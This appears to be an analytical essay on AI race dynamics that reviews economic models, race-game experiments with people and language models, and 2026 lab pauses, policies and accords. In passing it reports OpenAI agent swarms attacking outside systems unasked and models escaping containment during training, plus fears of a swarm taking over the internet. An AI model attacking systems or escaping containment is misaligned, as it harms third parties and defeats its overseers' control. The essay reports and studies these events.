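### The prize and the uncounted danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares the speed that competing laboratories choose with the speed they would choose together. In its model, three laboratories go through a period of fast progress that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory uses a constant share of its computing power to make its models more capable, always uses 5% for safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out the value of all three.

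Slowing down lets safety researchers learn more before each new level of capability, but it also keeps each dangerous model in use for longer. Gan assumes that a year of safety work cuts the hazard at every later level to about 36% of what it would have been. If safety researchers learned nothing, delay would only add danger, and the laboratories would have no reason to slow down even if they acted together. Gan thus assumes that more time for safety work makes a catastrophe much less likely, a premise that people who make the motive claim usually leave unstated.

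The laboratories go faster than they would if they acted together, for two reasons. First, they are competing for a prize worth half of the industry's final value, and finishing early improves the odds of winning it. A laboratory a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with a third if all three are level. Second, each laboratory ignores most of the danger it creates, because its research endangers the value of all three companies and it counts only the loss of its own.

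Let *V* be the amount by which one more month of delay would lower the total hazard. A racing laboratory accepts the delay only if:

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* is the monthly discount rate (how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later), *κ* measures how much a head start helps, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's numbers, the right-hand side is 8.3% a month. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for each laboratory, no laboratory gains on another and they take into account all the danger to one another, so the condition is only *V* ≥ *r*, where *r* is 0.25% a month. Racing laboratories therefore refuse many delays that they would all accept under a common rule.

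In the main scenario, racing laboratories use 50% of their computing power for capability research and get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they use 0.06% and take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe. Gan chose the rule to maximise the laboratories' joint payoff, giving no weight to anyone else's life, so in this model even a cartel of selfish companies would almost stop its capability research.

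Progress continues under the rule because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever the laboratories do. After 69 months there would be almost 3,000 times as much, and 0.06% of that would exceed all the computing power the laboratories had at the start. If investors paid for fewer chips once progress slowed, the period would last even longer.

Gan acknowledges that the inputs are assumptions about a scenario. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories would spend half of their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of the contest so that the model produced that share. The model therefore shows how much the contest would have to matter for laboratories to race that hard, but not whether they would.

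The inputs also determine how much of the added danger comes from the contest. If Gan removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to the common rule's result. If the laboratories first start to count all the danger that their own research creates, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest accounts for only the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A laboratory that ignores two-thirds of the danger is also more easily tempted by the prize. Gan repeated the calculation for a less dangerous technology:

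| | 75% chance of catastrophe when racing | 25% chance of catastrophe when racing |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance under the common rule** | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| **Contest's share of the added risk, removed first** | 91% | 69% |
| **Contest's share, removed second** | 39% | 20% |
| **Average of the two orders** | 65% | 44% |

So the contest explains most of the added danger only if the technology is very dangerous to begin with. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, no contest, however strong, makes the assumed 50% research share a stable choice. The median AI researcher in the surveys led by Grace put the chance of extinction or a similar outcome at about 5%. That estimate also covers futures with slower progress, so it should be lower than Gan's figure and the two are not directly comparable. Still, someone who shares the median researcher's view has little reason to adopt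 Gan's main scenario.

In other versions of the model, competing laboratories speed up when the danger falls. If every laboratory must spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, racing laboratories raise their capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 54%. When Gan makes safety research more productive, the laboratories cancel between 26% and 34% of the benefit by going faster. A safety breakthrough would still help, but less than if the laboratories kept to the same pace.

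Like Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, Gan finds more danger with more competitors. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two racing laboratories to 81% with four. Gan gives each new laboratory its own computing power, while Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed amount. Their agreement despite this difference makes the result more credible, but both models assume a valuable prize for getting ahead.

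### When selfish firms hold back

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) provides the best formal support for self-restraint. In its model, two firms can change speed at any time, from a complete pause (0) to racing (1), and each can see the other's progress. A safety threshold rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1, as researchers and institutions learn to handle more capable systems. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once either firm goes above it, a disaster may happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits.

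A firm's profit grows at a rate *α* as its own capability rises at full speed, and shrinks at a rate *β* as its rival's does. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms gain if they advance together. If the hazard is a constant *λ* above the threshold, there are three possibilities:

- When *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race, and no lasting agreement to keep to the threshold can hold.
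- When *λ* is between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, they may either race or pace themselves.
- When *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, they can pace themselves, and racing regardless of the circumstances is no longer a stable outcome.

The lower limit comes from comparing two equal firms that both race with the same firms both keeping to the threshold. Racing makes their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) but exposes them to the hazard. If the hazard is smaller than the extra growth, they prefer to race even if they could trust each other completely.

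The upper limit concerns a leader whose rival never slows down. If the leader keeps to the threshold for a while, it gives up growth of (1 − *g*)*α* but avoids the hazard, because its rival is still too far behind to create one. If the hazard is larger than the growth it gives up, the leader slows down even though its rival will not.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing adds 30% a year to a firm's profit, that a racing rival takes away 20%, and that safety advances at half of racing speed. Firms then race if the annual hazard is below 5% and have reason to hold back if it is above 15%. Between those limits, what they do depends on what they expect of each other.

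In the middle range, both firms are better off if both pace themselves, but neither can bring this about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down against a rival that always races is about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced. Pacing can still last if each firm will start racing as soon as the other does, because the threat makes cheating unprofitable. This requires each firm to see what its rival is doing, and Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain.

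The result is impressive because it holds even for firms that care only about profit, have no regulator, and ignore harm to anyone else. Firms that also cared about their employees' lives would hold back at a lower hazard. Faster safety progress helps too, because firms then give up less growth by waiting. Patience also helps if the hazard increases the further the firms get above the threshold.

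But the firms act on their estimate of the hazard, which may be much too low. Suppose that in the example above both firms think the hazard is 4% a year when it is really 20%. They race, expecting an 18% chance of disaster over five years, when the real chance is 63%. If they had known the true hazard, they would have had reason to hold back.

Experience may not correct the two firms in time. If the true hazard is 20% a year, there is a 67% chance that two years will pass without a disaster, and both firms could take that as evidence that they were right. They might learn more from smaller accidents, if those accidents have the same causes as the catastrophe would.

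The hazard depends on whichever firm is further ahead, so a single firm that wrongly thinks the technology is safe and races will eventually push the frontier above the threshold, whatever the other firm does. Real developers disagree widely about the risk. LeCun's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe is less than a thousandth of Amodei's. If their companies acted on these estimates, one might race in circumstances where the other would want to pause.

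Fudenberg and Koh also find that if capabilities are already far above the safety threshold, the leader may do best to race forever, even if it would have paused at a smaller gap. This is because safety would take a long time to catch up, and the existing models would stay dangerous throughout. If Christiano's doubts about controlling superintelligence are justified, real firms could get into this position. The model also assumes that safety improves at a fixed speed and that firms can see where the threshold is. In reality, laboratories fund much of the safety research, and they disagree about what level of capability is safe.

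### When greater danger stops nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion, that even an enormous catastrophe would not slow the race. In a simplified version of the argument, a rival is about to deploy AGI, which causes a catastrophe with probability *p* no matter who deploys it. If the catastrophe happens, every competitor loses *D*. A competitor that deploys first expects (1 − *p*)*V* − *pD*, where *V* is now the value of winning. One that stands aside expects −*pD*. The difference is (1 − *p*)*V*, which is positive however large *D* is.

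The harm from a catastrophe does not affect a competitor's decision to deploy, because the competitor faces it either way. This creates what Tan calls a "suicide region", in which competitors deploy even though they expect the outcome to be worse than nothing. The region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. Tan also expects that smaller disasters would not frighten competitors into stopping, since the winner would still take everything.

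The cancellation holds only if standing aside does not change *p*, the chance of catastrophe. If standing aside lowered that chance to *q*, it would reduce the expected loss by (*p* − *q*)*D*, which would outweigh the prize if the catastrophe, *D*, were large enough. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down makes everyone safer for a time because its rival has not yet reached dangerous capabilities. Tan's competitor cannot lower the risk this way because its rival is ready to deploy.

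Tan describes a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which two competitors can both hold back if the harm from misaligned AI outweighs the advantage of moving first. Tan thinks the results differ because that model covers the choice before a race begins, when each side can still influence the other, while the suicide region appears once the race is under way. If so, danger restrains competitors best early on or when one has a clear lead.

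Gan's scenario falls between these extremes. If one of three racing laboratories cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the others cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that rivals will follow a firm that credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model, rivals may even speed up if the prize is small compared with what else they stand to lose. A laboratory that says its restraint would achieve nothing is therefore probably exaggerating, but it should not expect to solve much of the problem alone.

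### People playing an AI race

All of these models assume that competitors calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave. The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and 340 completed the experiment. Each person ran an imaginary company that raced against one other company.

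In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a player's company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Against a Safe opponent, Unsafe earned 2.4 points that round and Safe earned 1. Against an Unsafe opponent, Unsafe earned 2 points and Safe earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The company in front at the end won 100 points, or the two split them if they were tied.

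Playing Unsafe carried the risk of a setback that wiped out all of a player's points, but only for players who won or tied. The risk increased with the proportion of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% in the three versions of the experiment.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. People did not play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Their general willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either. The researchers added the 10% version later, and the paper is inconsistent about the result. According to a caption, people made fewer Unsafe choices at 10% than at the higher risks, but the regression estimates suggest they made more, though this difference is not statistically significant.

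The findings about competition came from looking through the data afterwards. People were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if their opponent had just chosen Unsafe as they were if the opponent had chosen Safe. In another analysis, which allowed for some pairs being generally more reckless than others, that figure dropped to about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

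The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. Falling behind may have made people reckless, but the experiment does not establish it. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one further ahead was less likely to choose Unsafe next, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After choosing Unsafe themselves, players who were ahead seemed, if anything, more likely to choose it again.

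The payoffs could also have produced much of this behaviour without any fear of losing. The following table gives a player's expected points in a race of nine rounds, the average length that the rules imply, if both players stick to one choice throughout:

| | Opponent always Safe | Opponent always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always Safe** | 59 | 5.4 |
| **Always Unsafe, 10% maximum risk** | 109.4 | 61.2 |
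| **Always Unsafe, 60% maximum risk** | 48.6 | 27.2 |
| **Always Unsafe, 90% maximum risk** | 12.2 | 6.8 |

At every level of risk, a player whose opponent always plays Unsafe does better by always playing Unsafe than by always playing Safe, so copying a reckless opponent is often a good strategy. When the maximum risk is 10%, there is hardly a dilemma, because two Unsafe players each expect a slightly higher payoff than two Safe ones.

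The rules also reward recklessness in players who fall behind. Against an opponent who always plays Unsafe, a player who chooses Safe once and Unsafe for the other eight rounds finishes half a step behind with 16.6 points. That player cannot suffer a setback, because only winners and tied players face one. Playing Unsafe throughout and tying earns only 6.8 points when the maximum risk is 90%. The game differs here from an existential catastrophe, which would also destroy the company in second place.

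Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they studied risk that falls only on the person who takes it, and that real safety failures often harm others. This limits what their experiment can add to Tan's dispute with Fudenberg and Koh, which is about a catastrophe that everyone shares. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that competition made people less safe.

The failed prediction about risk is more informative, because the result was not built into the payoffs. Against a Safe opponent, raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% cuts the value of always playing Unsafe by three-quarters. Careful calculation should have shown participants this drop, yet they played Unsafe about equally often at both risk levels. If company leaders respond to danger this weakly, they may keep racing at risk levels where the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model would stop. But a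 few hundred people playing a short online game for points had much less reason to study the odds than a company would, and much less help doing it.

### Language models playing the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026), which the same two researchers also worked on, uses AI players. Seven language models played the two-player race at the same three levels of risk. The team compared 60 records of play from each model with the records of 340 people. Some models also played in groups of three to five.

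Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano was close to people at 54%, while Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People's strategies varied far more than those of any one model. For example, all of the Claude Opus 5 players followed one of two patterns, and in both patterns each side chose Safe in the first round.

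These results cast doubt on the idea that payoffs alone determine behaviour, because every player faced the same ones. They do not show that one company's models are generally safer than another's, because a model trained to be careful might choose an option called Safe for its name, without working out its payoff.

Pham and colleagues tested whether a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it could work out how a round would change the state of the race only 22% of the time, and the expected payoff only 17% of the time. They also replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q and set the race in different stories. Six of the stories changed how the model played when P meant Safe, but none did when Q meant Safe, although the game was identical. This model is much weaker than the leading ones, so its failures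 are weak evidence about how well the others understood the race.

Instructions also made a large difference. In the larger groups, when GPT-5-nano was in front, it chose Unsafe 6% of the time if the prompt described a company executive with little appetite for risk, and 63% of the time if the executive was risk-loving. Without any description of the executive, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was last than when it was leading, as the title of the human study would suggest, but with a risk-loving executive it took fewer risks when it was last.

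In the groups of three to five, Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players, and the pattern differed from model to model. This is only weak evidence against the prediction that more competitors make a race more dangerous, because the players could not move resources from safety to speed, as the firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' work do, and their choices could not harm anyone who had lost.

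## What companies and investors have done under pressure

Frontier laboratories are running the race that these games imitate, so their conduct should be a better guide to it than the choices of people playing for points. A company that fully intends to race can still publish an essay in favour of caution, but it is less likely to delay its own work, because it would lose money or part of its lead. A delay is therefore better evidence of caution than an essay. A commitment that someone outside the company can enforce would be the most reassuring, since the company could not drop it when caution became expensive. OpenAI and Anthropic have published a good deal about slowing down and have delayed some of their training, but they have accepted almost no enforceable limit on their pace.

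### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy promised that the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with a version that no longer made the promise unconditionally. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's main justification was a collective action problem, in which the danger depends on what every frontier developer does and a company that slows down alone will fall behind.

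In April 2025, OpenAI had already revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, so that it could adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risks have changed, and to announce any adjustment.

Anthropic justified changing its rule with reasoning very close to the economic argument for the motive claim, so the change is some of the best evidence that competition weakens precautions. But competition is also a respectable excuse, and Anthropic may have found the promised safeguards harder to build than it expected. Some people who promoted such policies intended them mainly as a model for future regulation and expected them to contain escape clauses. Whatever the motive, a promise that lapses when a rival becomes reckless gives the least protection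 when the race is closest.

Anthropic made the same argument about pausing in June 2026. It called for leading laboratories to agree on a pause that outsiders could verify, and said that a company pausing alone would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, did not believe the call was genuine. He told Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). Events over the next few months provided some evidence for each view.

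### Calls to slow down, and the releases that followed

In July more than a thousand laboratory employees asked for the means to slow down, in *Pacing the Frontier*. On September 12 Amodei (2026), the leader of an AI company, used their phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for slowing the growth of capabilities. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

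Amodei, who heads a leading competitor in the AI race, also explained why he had changed his mind about the timing of a pause. When people first proposed one in 2023, he thought the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, and he compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Now he thought that an extra year or two of alignment work could "greatly reduce the risk" of something going seriously wrong. The claim about motives depends on the premise that extra time would reduce the risk. Amodei also wrote that commercial incentives can make the dangers more acute.

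Amodei's testimony is not neutral, however. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, argues that Amodei has to believe careful management can make AI safe, because otherwise he could not justify building it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that careless developers can make the danger much worse, but thinks even Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate", as would someone who holds the technology claim.

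The day before Amodei's essay appeared, Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that Sam Altman had raised the idea of a voluntary pause with other laboratories at an OpenAI staff meeting. The heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft publicly endorsed Amodei's call within hours, while Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia dissented, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a technology analyst's newsletter.

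Then the companies released more models. On September 29 OpenAI presented products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, eight weeks after Amodei's essay. The model scored a record 174 on an index of capability that Epoch AI, a research group, compiles from many tests. The previous record was 169, set by GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched by early September. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so a five-point gain would normally have taken about four months. OpenAI's next version roughly matched the new record by mid-November.

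These releases show that the calls for pacing had no visible effect on the frontier in their first two months. They are weaker evidence of bad faith. A model released in November was probably well into development by September, and Amodei had warned that progress would still seem fast. He proposed that companies take enough time over safeguards, which they can do and still release a better model. The critics' case would be stronger if Anthropic had skipped a safeguard to meet a deadline.

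Some insiders told Mills (2026) that the race for supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with safety. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills's article, describes OpenAI and Anthropic as under pressure to keep offering better models, because investors value the companies in the trillions and customers can switch to cheaper models that anyone can download. Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, still gives talks to employees of AI companies. He said they keep asking themselves, "Should we stop? Are we the good guys?"

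Kokotajlo does not believe that AI can be scaled up safely. That view is closer to the technology claim than to the motive claim, and he has held such views since at least 2024, so we can learn little from his opinion about what changed in 2026. Akshay Krishnaswamy, Palantir's chief architect, disagreed with him and told Mills that people can work out how to scale models safely. Krishnaswamy has an interest in that answer because Palantir sells AI software.

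Anthropic supplied more direct evidence. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's research AI does, how well the company oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic added that it would expect these numbers to shift if companies coordinated on pacing, but it did not say by how much. The company therefore expects that it would act differently if the race eased, as the motive claim implies.

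### Training that OpenAI and Anthropic delayed

OpenAI slowed down twice in 2026, each time after its models had broken out of their limits. In August it stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores. OpenAI then resumed part of the work but kept its largest planned run on hold. It also began to monitor such training more closely, and estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored work, according to Liu Xiaojie (2026) in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

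The timing makes this look costly. Investors were disappointed that OpenAI's revenue had grown by only 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic had earned over $11.5 billion in the same quarter. That OpenAI did not hurry under these conditions suggests that financial pressure does not always decide the matter.

But Altman said OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and the pause would affect later ones. The company therefore gave up some future capability but kept its next product. Liu also says online commenters suspect that laboratories might start using safety as an excuse for training runs that had simply gone badly. People outside OpenAI would find it hard to tell whether a pause was really for safety.

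Computing power was scarce too. Siddiqui reports that in September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because so many customers were using Astra. If a company in that position paused training briefly, it could use the idle chips to serve paying customers, provided the chips suit both jobs. The pause would then cost it less, at least until customers left for a rival's next model.

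The second slowdown, in late September, was broader. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, and stopped running them with tools, until it had checked its repairs and done more adversarial testing. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that the model responsible would never resume training. OpenAI planned to start a fresh run with better alignment, and throwing away work it had already paid for is harder to dismiss as publicity.

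Anthropic announced its own delay on November 30. It postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November until at least January to give itself time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision. He wrote that a six-week delay was "very substantial" when American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he might extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

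Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and it was moving more than 100 technical staff from capability work to safety and security. Skilled researchers are among a laboratory's scarcest resources, so moving them may set Anthropic back more than the six weeks. The pause in releases probably set it back less at first, since Fable 5.2 had gone on sale three weeks earlier and remained on sale.

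Investors did not seem to mind the announcement. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% that morning, to $98.85, according to Parekh. The company had gone public less than two weeks before, and its shares had since dipped below their initial price of $83. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company faced growing criticism from the AI safety community at the time.

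If shareholders welcome a delay, they are not forcing the company to race, which weakens the motive claim. But a delay that raises the share price is also a poor test of whether Anthropic would put safety before money. One morning's trading is not enough to establish why the price rose. Investors might have thought that safer models would sell better, that six weeks was too short to matter, or that the laws Amodei was proposing would help Anthropic.

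Anthropic's other new measure is a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, the company will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, though safety researchers can use it immediately. Amodei calls this an experiment and wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, thinks the offer is hopelessly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that after six more generations of Claude, Anthropic could no longer stop its AI. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add only 84 days. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any opportunity to delay, whatever its rivals do.

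His calculation counts the wait only as extra time before the end. Two weeks could be worth more if testers used them to find a fault that stopped the next step. Still, two weeks is short compared with the work it interrupts. If a new generation took four months, 14 days would lengthen the cycle by at most 12%, and by less if researchers kept working with the previous model. Waiting 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by up to 50–75%. The difference between the two offers is a rough measure of how much caution Anthropic thinks it can exercise alone.

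### Proposals for a common limit

If caution makes a company lose ground to its competitors, a limit that applied to everyone would reduce that disadvantage. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, therefore proposed a law for companies at or near the frontier. It would require them to assess risks before training and before release, give government or licensed testers the power to block a model, and place outside evaluators inside every laboratory. It would also impose the waiting period and forbid a company from passing certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety. He wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they obey the new rules.

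Amodei still calls a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable," partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He also describes one way competition has helped safety. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but suspects that some applicants mention a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

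On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Their proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, also says it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI." The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Downes (2026), an education researcher, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, in a short commentary of the same title.

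That criticism is fair if each laboratory decides for itself when its safeguards are sufficient, but too harsh if someone independent decides, because pacing means raising a limit only after safety catches up. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a version closer to letting each laboratory decide. Laboratories could individually adopt common limits and promise not to cross each one until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models.

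Pachocki also suggested how to measure capability. Laboratories train a model to predict text, one fragment at a time, before they train it to be an assistant. The model's *loss* is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the fragment that came next, and its *perplexity* is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right fragment a probability of one in eight has a loss of about 2.1 and a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options. If it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. To limit capability, laboratories would agree on a perplexity that their models must not go below.

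OpenAI published its own record of loss, and Pachocki admitted that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for accepting a real disadvantage. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published his company's figures in return on December 4. The limits are still only a proposal, but both companies have given up private information to make them possible.

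Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Loss misses much of what makes models capable, laboratories could easily game it, and a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which loss does not measure. The last objection is serious because models learn much of their skill at coding and science during reinforcement learning, the stage that worried OpenAI enough to stop in August. A laboratory could fully comply with a limit on perplexity while continuing the training that OpenAI had thought it should interrupt.

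Antitrust law may also make it harder for companies to slow down together, because competitors that agree to do so can look like a cartel. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Amodei's call had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination would need government help.

### The White House accord

The government's main contribution so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six executives signed on September 29, 2026. The executives were Amodei for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI, Huang for Nvidia, Sundar Pichai for Google and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and the accord covers both current and future frontier models.

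According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should set up four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again.
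- An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The first layer covers training, which improves on policies that begin at release. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes wording under which companies are to "partner with" an auditor, so each company apparently chooses its own. The reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish them.

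The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. Its signatories accept that turning the measures into law may one day make sense. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may increase its models' capabilities. Gan modelled laboratories racing for a prize and found that the accord would not slow them down. Companies that follow the accord may catch more faults, which could reduce the danger at any given speed.

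The attendees disagreed about what they had achieved. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as finished, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The public might side with Amodei. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development.

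The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report, also notes that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee that supports Trump. The donation means that the companies have some influence over the only person who could hold them to a moral promise. It does not explain the accord's weakness, since Trump had his own reasons for opposing new rules.

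### Money committed before anyone has earned it

Sacks and Trump want the industry to keep growing, and investors have already paid for a lot of growth. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count cited in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to about $740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, compared with about $410 billion in 2025.

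A company makes these commitments years before it knows what its future models will earn, and the payments fall due whether or not the models are ready. Such debts do not always make early release worthwhile, though they seem to reward it. If a company must pay $5 billion this month whatever it does, the payment is no reason to prefer one release date to another.

The obligation matters when money is running out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory owes $5 billion a month for data centres and earns $3 billion a month from its present models. A new model, ready in one month, would raise its earnings to $6 billion a month. With $30 billion in the bank, the laboratory could survive 15 months without the new model. It could afford to delay the release for six more weeks of testing, though it would lose $4.5 billion in earnings. With only $4 billion, it would run out of money after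 two months, two weeks before the delayed release. It would then have to find new investors, break its contracts or skip the tests.

Speculative investment therefore adds most to the danger when companies owe much more than they earn and depend on lenders who might refuse them new loans. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft have more protection than laboratories that sell only AI because they make large profits from other businesses, although the building boom has pushed Alphabet, like Meta, into spending more cash than it brings in.

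Anthropic's filings show third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). The company made an operating loss of $567 million after an operating profit the quarter before, and mainly blamed expensive short-term contracts for computing power. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly from an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares.

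The filing also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is around 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. But revenue grew by 47% in that quarter, and a year of growth at that rate would bring it to about $79 billion a quarter. Anthropic could manage the commitments if revenue grew at close to that rate, but they would be ruinous if growth soon stopped. It therefore needs customers to keep buying much more AI, and better models are the most obvious way to persuade them.

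Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Basu reports from a leaked copy. People bought the shares anyway. Some may not have believed the warning, and others may have thought their own purchase would make no difference.

Public shareholders also have almost no power to make Anthropic go faster. A separate trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. The seven co-founders own a company that holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Each founder has promised to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing that vote. Fortune described the arrangement in October 2026.

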